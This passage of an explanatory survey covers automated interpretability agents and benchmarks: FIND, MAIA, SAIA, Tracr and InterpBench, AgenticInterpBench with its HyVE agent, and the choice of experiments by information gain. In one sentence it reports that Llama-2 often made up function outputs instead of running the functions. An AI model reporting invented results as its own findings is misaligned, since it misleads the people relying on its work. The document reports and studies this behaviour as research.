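One concept function responds to road transport. GPT-4, acting as the agent, first tested the words "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" scored 0.98 and the others almost nothing. It then tried four emotions, which also scored almost nothing, and "bicycle" and "airplane", which scored 0.41 and 0.001. This suggested transport, so the agent tested more vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" close to zero. The agent narrowed its hypothesis to ground transport and ran a last test. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter" and "submarine" scored about 0.001. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

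The investigation is sensible and the answer is nearly right. But a train is a ground vehicle, so the agent should have inferred from its low score that the concept was narrower. The agent also had no grounds for saying "vehicles", since it never tried other words about roads, such as "motorway" or "traffic light". The matching test would rarely catch either mistake, because it takes its two wrong examples at random from other functions. Apart from the one for rail transport, few of those functions have examples that the agent's description would wrongly cover.

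The agent did worse on a numeric function,

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2,

which stays at 9.7, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays at 0.7. After a few widely spaced inputs had shown a high value on one side and a low value on the other, the agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50. This was a good experiment. The output was 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so the results showed exactly where the fall was. The agent nevertheless reported that the function fell between −6 and 0, and wrote code to match.

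That code would still count as a success. It is badly wrong only on a stretch of about a dozen units out of 256, so its normalised error would be about 0.04 if the test inputs are spread evenly over the range. An agent can therefore succeed on this benchmark despite misreading an experiment.

### What GPT-4 missed

GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded on 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions. Its descriptions of string functions scored much higher, at 0.82, probably more because the matching test was lenient than because GPT-4 understood functions that it failed to code.

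The other models of the time did worse than GPT-4, partly because they experimented less. GPT-4 queried each function about four times on average, while Llama-2, an open model from Meta, averaged 1.4 queries and often made up the outputs instead of running the function.

GPT-4 almost always missed the exceptions in the fact functions. For the capitals function, it typically reported the general rule and left out South America. These omissions barely lowered its score, since only two of the ten test examples fell under the exception. GPT-4 even scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without.

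### Starting from common words

For the word functions, Schwettmann and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, the agent chose all its own inputs. In the second, a model wrote its description from ten words and their outputs, without running any experiments. Two of the ten words were related to the function and eight were not. In the third, the agent received the same ten words and could then experiment. The matching-test scores were:

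| Model | Type of function | Own experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | Facts | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | Concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | Facts | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Giving GPT-4 two relevant words raised its score on concepts from 0.56 to 0.89, and its own experiments then did not raise it further. The researchers attributed the low score to a narrow search. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to the New York Times.

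The agent had an early clue to the road transport function because "car" happened to be among the first six words. If the concept had been arachnids, all six would probably have scored low, and the agent would have had no hint about what to try next. An agent in that position can only keep guessing, and if it guesses the words that come most readily to a language model, it may never reach an unusual concept. Better reasoning about results does not help when every result is close to zero. Experiments did help with functions based on facts, where testing almost any country reveals a rule about capitals.

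The people who chose the two relevant words knew the answer. Nobody can choose inputs that way for a real neuron, but the texts or images that activate it most serve the same purpose, so many later agents start with them.

GPT-4's scores are out of date, but much stronger models can still fail to work out hidden systems. In *ChipProgramBench* (2026), agents must rebuild digital circuits by sending signals to their pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 20. They did far more work than GPT-4 had. GPT-6 Astra typically spent over five hours on a trial and ran its probe 55 times. The circuits are also much harder than FIND's functions, so the success rates are not comparable.

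Choosing their own experiments also helps some models more than others. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve models tried to reconstruct 75 hidden programs that play games such as poker. The best, GPT-5, removed 72% of the initial difference between its program's moves and the hidden program's, and the weakest removed 34%. In one comparison, models either only watched the hidden program play or could also write opponents designed to expose its rules. Being able to write opponents reduced GPT-5's average error only from 0.16 to 0.15, where 0 means identical moves. DeepSeek v4 Pro's error fell from 0.26 to 0.20, and two smaller models gained nothing on average. As in FIND, a model that already has informative observations may not need many experiments of its own.

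### MAIA and its synthetic neurons

FIND's agent could only enter words and numbers. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, MAIA, which has tools for studying vision models. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and writes each experiment as a short Python program. A program can fetch the 15 images in a large dataset that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a description, or edit an existing image, and then measure the neuron's activation on the results.

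MAIA can edit images to make controlled comparisons. If a neuron responds to a dog on grass, MAIA can replace the dog with a lion and leave the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. It can also make pictures that no dataset is likely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can have a second copy of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypotheses so far, describe what a group of images have in common.

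To have known answers to check against, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector that searches images for whatever a text prompt names. Some neurons respond to one thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Each neuron's activation is the detector's confidence.

Eight interpretability researchers studied a quarter of these neurons with the same tools and instructions as MAIA. They usually needed about seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for hard ones, according to the appendix of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Ten judges then saw the true rule and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the rule better. They preferred MAIA's description to the human one in 53% of cases, and to MILAN's in 73%. MILAN is an older one-shot system that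 describes the images that activate a neuron most.

The comparison with people covered only about 21 neurons, so 53% is effectively a tie. People may have been somewhat better, because their descriptions beat MILAN's in 83% of cases, compared with 73% for MAIA's, although the human figure comes from a smaller set of neurons. The judges had to pick one of two descriptions even if both were wrong, so the percentages do not show how many neurons MAIA explained correctly. An answer key could have shown this.

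Letting an agent generate images seems to help it label trained neurons in some networks but not in others. To score each label, Rott Shaham and colleagues had a language model pick image descriptions that fitted it, generated those images, and measured how strongly they activated the neuron. In CLIP, labels from an agent that could only generate images reached an average activation of 3.62, against 2.34 for an agent that could only look up existing images. In ResNet-152, the two averages were almost equal, at 3.56 and 3.53. An agent with the full set of tools did better than either restricted agent.

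MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any image in the dataset, then gave a final description specific to that scene without testing anything else. It was instructed to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than before, which may have encouraged this. An agent following this rule looks for ever stronger activations and can ignore a weak response that contradicts its hypothesis.

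In a later comparison on trained neurons, the best method overall was Linear Explanations, which runs no experiments. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to mark whether a described concept appeared in images, and used their answers to estimate how well each description tracked a neuron's activation across all images, not just those that activated it most. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It outperformed recent methods based on language models, including MAIA. This may be partly because a weighted sum can capture weak responses, which an agent looking for the strongest activation tends to leave out.

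The synthetic neurons are also easier to explain than real ones. They can respond only to things that the object detector can find from a text prompt, so every rule is an everyday concept with a name. The researchers could not imitate real neurons that detect edges or the pattern of spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. An agent could therefore explain all 85 neurons without proposing an idea that would surprise a person.

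### SAIA and planted dependences

MAIA decided when to stop. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) required its successor, SAIA, to test its conclusion before stopping. SAIA studies whole vision models and looks for unintended dependences, such as a vase detector's reliance on flowers.

SAIA, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, experiments much as MAIA does until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then writes prompts for 20 new images, all containing the object. Ten should score high and ten should score low if the conclusion is right. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA looks for what it missed and starts another round. For example, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. Among the new images, bears that a child was playing with scored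 highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs took two to four rounds, and the limit was ten, at a cost of about $3.

The researchers built 130 object detectors with 18 kinds of known dependence, including dependence on colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each detector combines two existing models. The first finds the object, say a bird, and gives a score. The second checks for the planted condition, say a beach, and the detector reduces the score if the condition is absent. A larger reduction makes the dependence stronger.

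SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' scores better with each round, and better than a one-shot description, a MAIA-style agent, and the best of ten runs of that agent. The last comparison shows that the gain did not come merely from making more attempts. But SAIA, like DAFI, has an advantage on this test because it revises its conclusions against a very similar score. Its lead was smaller on a fairer measure, in which GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the planted rule. GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of cases when the dependence was strong.

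The self-test helps most when a rule combines conditions. Li and colleagues built five detectors that required two conditions at once, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both conditions in four of the five, and the MAIA-style agent in none. They also built five detectors for which either condition was enough. SAIA found both conditions in one of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none.

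The difference follows from how the self-test works. Suppose SAIA has concluded only that the detector prefers wooden benches. If the detector also requires a beach, many images of wooden benches will score low, so the conclusion fails and the search continues. If either condition is enough, every wooden bench will score high and the other benches will score low unless one happens to be on a beach, so the incomplete conclusion passes. The self-test therefore catches claims that are too broad much more reliably than claims that are too narrow.

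SAIA also did worse on dependences that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men, though further rounds still helped. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's biases limit which hypotheses it considers. The image generator has similar biases. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it nearly always drew a man, so an agent studying a tie detector may never compare men and women wearing ties. The agent's search is narrow, as in FIND, but here it starts from common associations instead of common words.

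The instructions also supplied much of the search space. They listed settings, race, gender and age as things for SAIA to consider, and gave two sample answers, preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. Colour, setting, gender and age account for most of the dependences in the benchmark. The result therefore shows that SAIA can find which of several familiar kinds of dependence a model has, but is much weaker evidence of whether it would think of an unfamiliar kind.

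Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on trained models and reported previously undocumented dependences. SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector used for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In real photographs, pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. SAIA also found that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, but the difference in real photographs was small (0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one).

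### What a function does and how a network computes it

All three agents studied input-output behaviour. FIND's agent saw only a function's inputs and outputs, and SAIA saw only images and scores. MAIA could measure a neuron inside a network, but it experimented by changing the images, not by changing activations directly. An agent could score perfectly on these tests without learning anything about how the outputs were produced.

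The FIND functions that run on small trained networks show how an agent can describe behaviour well without identifying the mechanism. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so the network approximates a curve by joining straight segments. If the researchers trained one to imitate a sine wave, an agent that answered "sine wave" would describe its behaviour well and pass. The answer would still be wrong as an account of the mechanism, because nothing in the network computes a sine. The road transport function raises the same problem on a larger scale. The agent's description is nearly right, but the agent learned nothing about the language model with 13 billion weights that performs the computation.

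Such a test would also fail on the network that outputs the fraction of 'x's, because the marks, identity and position hypotheses would all get perfect scores.

Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They suggest extending it to the separate steps inside a circuit, which would require an answer key that covers the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. A transformer compiled from a known program has such a key.

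## Circuits built from known programs

To get a transformer whose workings they already know, researchers first write a program and then make a network that implements it. AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark published by Khan and colleagues in June 2026, tests agents on 84 such networks. It depends on three earlier projects: a programming language called RASP, a compiler called Tracr and a collection of retrained networks called InterpBench.

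### From a program to a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and computes new sequences of the same length. Elementwise operations change each element separately, as an MLP does. A select operation specifies which positions each position draws on, like an attention pattern. An aggregate operation averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. A program cannot repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

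The network that outputs the running fraction of 'x's comes from a program of three lines. With the variables renamed, they are:

- marks = (tokens == 'x')
- so_far = select(positions, positions, ≤)
- output = aggregate(so_far, marks)

In a three-letter sequence, the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, so averaging the selected marks gives the running fraction.

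*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without any training. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates every elementwise operation into an MLP and every select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns these parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and assembles them into the model's weights.

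The compiled running-fraction network is almost too easy to interpret. Its residual stream has 14 numbers per token, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running fraction. Anyone who printed these numbers could read off the mechanism. A network that learned the task from data would spread the same quantities over many dimensions.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The running-fraction network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network also got nearly every answer right. It had become more natural, but its layers no longer computed quite what the program specified, so the program could no longer serve as an exact standard for checking explanations of the network. The original represented each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while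 the compressed network seems to have used a single number.

### Retraining that keeps the circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with natural-looking weights and known circuits. Before training each one from scratch, they decided which of its components should carry out each step of the program. They also included spare attention heads that should do nothing for the task.

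The training relies on interchange interventions, the same swaps that test a mechanistic hypothesis. At each step, the procedure swaps an activation in the new network and the matching variable in the compiled one, and penalises the new network if the two outputs differ. An earlier version of this training stopped there, which left a loophole. It never swapped the spare components, so they could take over part of the computation, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. The stricter version also swaps activations in the spare components and penalises any change in the output. For most of the networks, the quantity that training minimises is

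L = L(assigned) + w · L(spare) + L(answers),

where L(assigned) and L(spare) are the penalties for the two kinds of swap, w is a weight, and L(answers) penalises wrong outputs when nothing has been swapped.

The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks. For the running-fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of the retrained and compiled networks with that of a network trained only on the right answers. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the retrained network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

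The known circuits are a good but imperfect answer key. Swapping a single spare component, or replacing it with its average, almost never changes a retrained network's output, but zeroing it sometimes does. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely accurate, though they point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. In the running-fraction network, they replaced all the spare components with their averages at once. Almost no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the right value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. Changing so many components together may put the network into states that never occur in normal use, but it would still be too strong to claim that the spare components do nothing.

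### What AgenticInterpBench asks

Gupta and colleagues built their collection to test localisation methods. Khan and colleagues turned it into a test of explanation by tracing each component back to the variable it computes and recording its role. They left out the circuit for indirect objects because an agent might remember published research on it. The remaining 84 circuits contain 163 components, about two per circuit on average and at most ten.

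An agent receives the network, five examples of inputs and outputs, and a list of the components in the circuit. It must describe each component's role in a sentence, assign it one of five tags, and say what task the whole network performs. The tags are:

| Tag | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Turns each element into another value, such as its square | 72 |
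| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects whether an element has some property | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

An agent that always answered "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. Each component's name shows whether it is an MLP or an attention head, so an agent could answer "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head without running any experiments. It would then be right for 104 components, or 64%. Tag accuracy therefore has to be well above 64% to be much evidence of understanding.

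Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the written answers against the key. They score each component's description as 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly correct) or 1 (correct), and mark each description of the task as right or wrong. When the judges disagree, the lower score counts, because Khan and colleagues consider it worse to credit a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one. This rule also limits how much a judge can favor answers from its own model.

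The judges seem reliable. Khan and colleagues had two people grade the answers for 17 components from ten tasks, without knowing which model had written them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two people was 0.83 for component descriptions and 0.96 for task descriptions. Kappa between the people and the judges, again taking the lower score on each side, was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

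### How HyVE works through a circuit

Khan and colleagues also built an agent for the benchmark, called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It studies one component at a time.

In the observation stage, HyVE plans what to measure, such as the component's activations on different tokens, but it is not yet allowed to change any activations. It then writes Python code for the measurement, runs it and summarises the result. From this summary, it proposes a hypothesis about what the component computes, which inputs it uses and what it passes on.

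To validate the hypothesis, HyVE plans an intervention, predicts the result and runs the experiment. It can use ready-made functions for ablation and patching or write its own. If its code fails, it reads the error message and tries again, with up to five attempts per stage. It then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis, with instructions to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it proposes a new hypothesis that takes the failure into account. If it has no supported hypothesis after three rounds on a component, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and moves on.

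HyVE sees the five tags only after studying every component. Khan and colleagues withhold them because an agent that knew the categories would tend to look for one that fits instead of asking what the component does. Real circuits also come without a list of possible roles. Withholding the tags probably lowers HyVE's scores a little, because its descriptions would match the key more closely if it knew them from the start. After assigning the tags, HyVE summarizes how information flows through the circuit and what task the network performs.

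An explanation can pass through these stages and still be partly wrong. In one run on the running-fraction network, HyVE correctly described the attention head as computing the share of 'x's so far, but added that it attends mainly to the positions with an 'x'. The head actually attends equally to all positions so far. If it attended only to the 'x's, the average of the marks would be 1 from the first 'x' onward, and the network's output would be wrong.

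Khan and colleagues give an example test plan for this head, in which HyVE proposed to replace the head's output with its average and check whether the effect depended on the running fraction. Like most ablations, this tests whether the head matters but not how it works, so it could not catch the mistake that printing the attention pattern would have revealed.

### Results for four models

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

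| Model | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag accuracies overstate how well the agents understood the components, because an agent could score 64% from component names alone. Qwen3-Coder, a much smaller open model, beat that baseline by only three points, and its description score of 0.25 suggests that it understood little. Even Claude beat the baseline by only 15 points. The description score is more informative because an agent has to state what a component does in this particular network.

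Task accuracy has a different weakness because the agent can often infer the task from the five examples alone. More than half of the tasks apply one function to each element, such as taking its square root or checking whether it is prime. Someone who saw (2, 3, 5) become (4, 9, 25) could infer squaring without examining the network. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. This is sensible for getting the task right, but it makes a correct answer weak evidence that the agent found the correct mechanism.

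A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, supports this. Khan and colleagues gave it the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the same information as HyVE on 31 of the tasks, but no prescribed stages. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in the other 4. Its task accuracy was still 0.767, the same as HyVE's. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, so its fixed stages seem to help it explain the components but not identify the network's overall task.

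HyVE is cheap enough to run on many circuits, at $0.40 to $1.76 each. The full benchmark cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini.

### Whether validation is the bottleneck

Khan and colleagues conclude that the strong models usually form good hypotheses and that most failures arise in testing them. Part of the evidence comes from hand-grading the steps on the 17 components. One researcher scored each hypothesis from 0, if it ignored or contradicted the agent's own observations, to 2, if the observations fully supported it. Two people scored each test plan from 0 to 2 on whether it would really test the hypothesis, and the lower score counted.

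| Model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Test plan is sound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Each of the three stronger models had just one hypothesis out of 17 that its observations only partly supported. Their test plans were clearly worse than their hypotheses, and good plans did not always lead to usable results. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only about half of its code ran, so it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Many of the errors were ordinary bugs, such as arrays of the wrong shape or position counts that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the sequence. Khan and colleagues suggest that better helper functions could prevent some of them.

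The ratings of test plans are less certain than the other scores because the two people agreed on them only moderately, with a kappa of 0.37 on these components and 0.46 on a larger set. The best and worst models are probably ranked correctly, but the gap between Gemini and Claude may not be meaningful.

A bigger problem is that a hypothesis can follow from an agent's observations and still be wrong, if the agent measured the wrong thing or too little. The ratings therefore show that the strong models reason sensibly from their observations, not that they usually propose the right mechanism.

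Khan and colleagues' own ablations help to check this. They ran the full benchmark again without the observation stage, and then without the validation loop, in which case HyVE passed its first hypothesis straight to the final stages. The scores changed as follows:

| Model | Stage removed | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Observation | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
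| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Validation | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Observation | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Validation | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | Observation | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | Validation | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Observation | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Validation | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder, removing validation made almost no difference. Some of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. When Khan and colleagues repeated the full procedure three times on 31 tasks, the standard deviation of task accuracy was 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's task accuracy barely varied between runs, so its losses are less likely to be due to chance.

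The small losses from removing validation are compatible with the view that validation is the bottleneck. If half of an agent's tests crash, removing the tests lowers its score only slightly, but fixing them might raise it a lot. But the same ablation gives a rough measure of how good the first hypotheses were, since the agents didn't revise them before the judges graded the descriptions. Without validation, the description scores were 0.53 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and 0.45 for GPT-5.4, only about half of the maximum, even though nearly all of the first hypotheses in the hand-rated sample followed from the observations.

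Even perfect tests would not close this gap, because the agent would still have to think of the right hypothesis. Claude's results suggest that it is weak at both proposing and testing hypotheses. Its code ran 93% of the time, and it resolved more components than any other model, usually by finding support for a hypothesis. Yet its final description score was only 0.58. Its first hypotheses must often have been wrong or incomplete, and its tests must have failed to reject many of them. On every measure, removing the observation stage also hurt Claude's results at least as much as removing validation, so the evidence an agent uses to form hypotheses seems to matter as much as how it tests them.

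Researchers could separate the two problems fairly easily by giving HyVE a list of hypotheses that includes the correct one and seeing how often its tests pick it out. They could also record how often a refuted hypothesis leads to a correct one in the next round. Khan and colleagues report neither result, so the claim that proposing hypotheses is not the main difficulty goes further than their evidence.

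They are right, however, that an agent shouldn't skip validation just because the scores would barely change. Without an answer key, a researcher cannot know whether an untested hypothesis is good.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues tested whether HyVE could handle a network that nobody had built around a program. They ran it on the circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to answer prompts such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) had located this circuit by restricting what the model could do until it failed.

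First, they prevented tokens from exchanging information in the early layers by replacing each token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The model still added correctly with this restriction up to layer 15, nearly halfway through its 32 layers. They then allowed only the last token to read from the others, and found that it needed to do so in just two layers, 15 and 16. With these restrictions, the model still gave the right answer to 99.5% of the sums that it could normally do. This suggests that the model can gather all three numbers at the last token and do the rest of the computation there, without needing to add the first two numbers early on and the third one later.

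This account covers where the numbers travel, but not what each component does. Khan and colleagues therefore chose ten components and worked out their roles with interventions on 99 prompts that the model answered correctly. One attention head brings the first number to the last token, and zeroing its output there reduces accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another brings the second number. The third number has a main head and two backups. Zeroing the first backup alone reduces accuracy only to 98%, but zeroing it when the main head is already off reduces accuracy from 75% to 41%. Zeroing the second backup as well reduces it to 12%. One MLP contributes to the sum in a way they could not describe precisely. The other four components are traps that look important only through the logit lens.

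Three people graded HyVE's descriptions against these roles, with the majority deciding:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's result is impressive, and its work on the second backup head shows how validation can help. Claude first proposed, based on the attention pattern, that this head was a main route for the third number, and predicted that accuracy would drop sharply without it. Accuracy did not drop as predicted, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup, disabled it together with the other two heads for the third number, and found the predicted drop. Without the first test, Claude would have reported a plausible but wrong role for the head. Validation helped more here than the benchmark averages would suggest, probably because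 so many components of the circuit look more important than they are.

Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark but got only one component right. It often treated a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component caused the answer. A good score on compiled circuits is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on a natural one, at least when the natural circuit has backups and misleading signals that the compiled circuits mostly lack.

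This case covers only one circuit with ten components, so a difference of two components between Claude and GPT-5.4 may be chance. Khan and colleagues found the reference roles through experiments like the ones HyVE runs, so those roles are not ground truth in the same sense as the benchmark's. If an intervention is misleading, the reference roles and HyVE's conclusions could be wrong in the same way. The models are unlikely to have recalled the roles, because *All for One* appeared after the reported end of their training data and did not assign these roles to individual components.

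### Small circuits and familiar programs

Lindner and colleagues warn that success on compiled networks is only a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, and Gupta and colleagues say much the same about their retrained networks. An agent that fails on a network with two relevant components will probably fail on a language model, but success on the small network does not show that it can handle a language model. Each of these networks does one task, whereas a language model does thousands with the same components, so a head may have several roles, and a description based on one task may miss most of them.

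A deeper objection is that the right explanation is always one that a person could have thought of. Each circuit follows a short program in a language designed for people to read, and Weiss and colleagues note that RASP can only express tasks for which a person can write down a solution. Real networks don't have this constraint. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on a task only occasionally arrive at the RASP solution by themselves, and even Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network departed from its program. The retraining in InterpBench deliberately prevents a network from finding its own algorithm, because the program would then no longer describe the network correctly.

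GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs in InterpBench. Another 59 come from *TracrBench*, a collection for which Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked GPT-4 to write 121 programs, kept the 49 that were correct and wrote the others by hand. Language models also suggested many of the tasks. This hardly weakens the objection, because if a language model could suggest a task and write the program for it, another language model can probably guess that program from a few examples.

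A harder test would use programs that neither people nor language models would be likely to write. Other researchers have generated many RASP programs by combining basic operations at random, to train networks that translate weights back into code. Thurnherr and Scheurer preferred designed programs because the random ones are often hard to decipher and do not correspond to realistic algorithms. Those traits would be useful for testing whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar mechanism. An agent that guessed the most natural program would usually be wrong, and the compiler would still provide the correct answer for comparison.

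## Whether agents design informative experiments and read them correctly

Human graders rated HyVE's test plans lower than its hypotheses. An agent can fail at testing hypotheses by running an experiment whose result would be the same whichever hypothesis is true, or by drawing the wrong conclusion from a good experiment.

### What makes an experiment informative

An experiment is informative if its result is likely under one live hypothesis and unlikely under its rivals. Suppose an agent studies a feature that activates strongly on the sentence "My cat sleeps on the windowsill". The feature may respond to the animal, or it may respond to the letters c-a-t wherever they occur. The agent gives the animal hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the letters hypothesis 0.2. It can now run one of two sentences:

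| Sentence | Chance of strong activation if the feature responds to the animal | Chance if it responds to the letters |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat wants its dinner" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Police arrested the copycat killer" | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after a result r:

P(h | r) = P(r | h) P(h) / P(r).

Here P(r) is the overall probability of the result, averaged over the hypotheses. If the copycat sentence activates the feature, the probability of the animal hypothesis falls from 0.8 to

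(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18.

If the sentence does not activate the feature, the probability rises to 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 0.97. The dinner sentence leaves the probability at 0.8 whether or not it activates the feature. An agent could test ten sentences about cats, see ten strong activations and be no closer to an answer.

Expected information gain turns this into a single number for each experiment. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which for probabilities p is U = −Σ p log₂ p. The gain from an experiment x is the current entropy minus the average entropy afterwards:

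gain(x) = U(now) − Σ P(r) U(after r).

The agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Testing the copycat sentence would leave 0.68 bits if it activates the feature (probability 0.22) and 0.17 bits if it does not. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.44 bits, compared with zero for the dinner sentence.

This calculation covers only the hypotheses on the agent's list. If the feature activates on almost any text, the copycat sentence will activate it too, and the agent will become more confident in the letters hypothesis, which is also false.

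### Choosing experiments in games and in biology

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) tested how models choose experiments in a game based on Zendo, where the player guesses a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks. The player sees one scene that obeys the rule, builds seven more and learns whether each one obeys it, then judges eight test scenes. Random guessing would score 4 out of 8 on average. In the paper's system, GPT-4 Turbo proposed a small pool of rules and revised those that fitted the results worst, while a separate calculation tracked each rule's probability.

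The system scored 4.72 when it asked a language model for a good experiment and 5.84 when it used random scenes. When the model suggested ten scenes and the system picked the one with the highest expected information gain, the score rose to 6.55, above the human average of 5.26. But picking the best of ten random scenes also scored 6.55, so the improvement came from the information-gain calculation rather than the model's suggestions. Piriyakulkij and colleagues concluded that models were effective at proposing and revising rules but did not consistently beat random guessing at proposing experiments.

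Random choice is an unusually strong baseline in this game because the researchers wrote the random generator by hand to produce sensible scenes, and a random handful of blocks will often distinguish between two simple rules. In interpretability, a random sentence would hardly ever activate a specific feature, such as one for tax forms, so an agent has to know roughly which inputs to try.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found that GPT-4o described hidden programs and formal languages better when it could choose some of its own inputs. A second copy of GPT-4o, given the same inputs and outputs, did worse than the first. A standard Bayesian learner did not consistently gain from GPT-4o's inputs either. So choosing inputs seems to have helped mainly by making GPT-4o check its own guesses, and less by producing better data.

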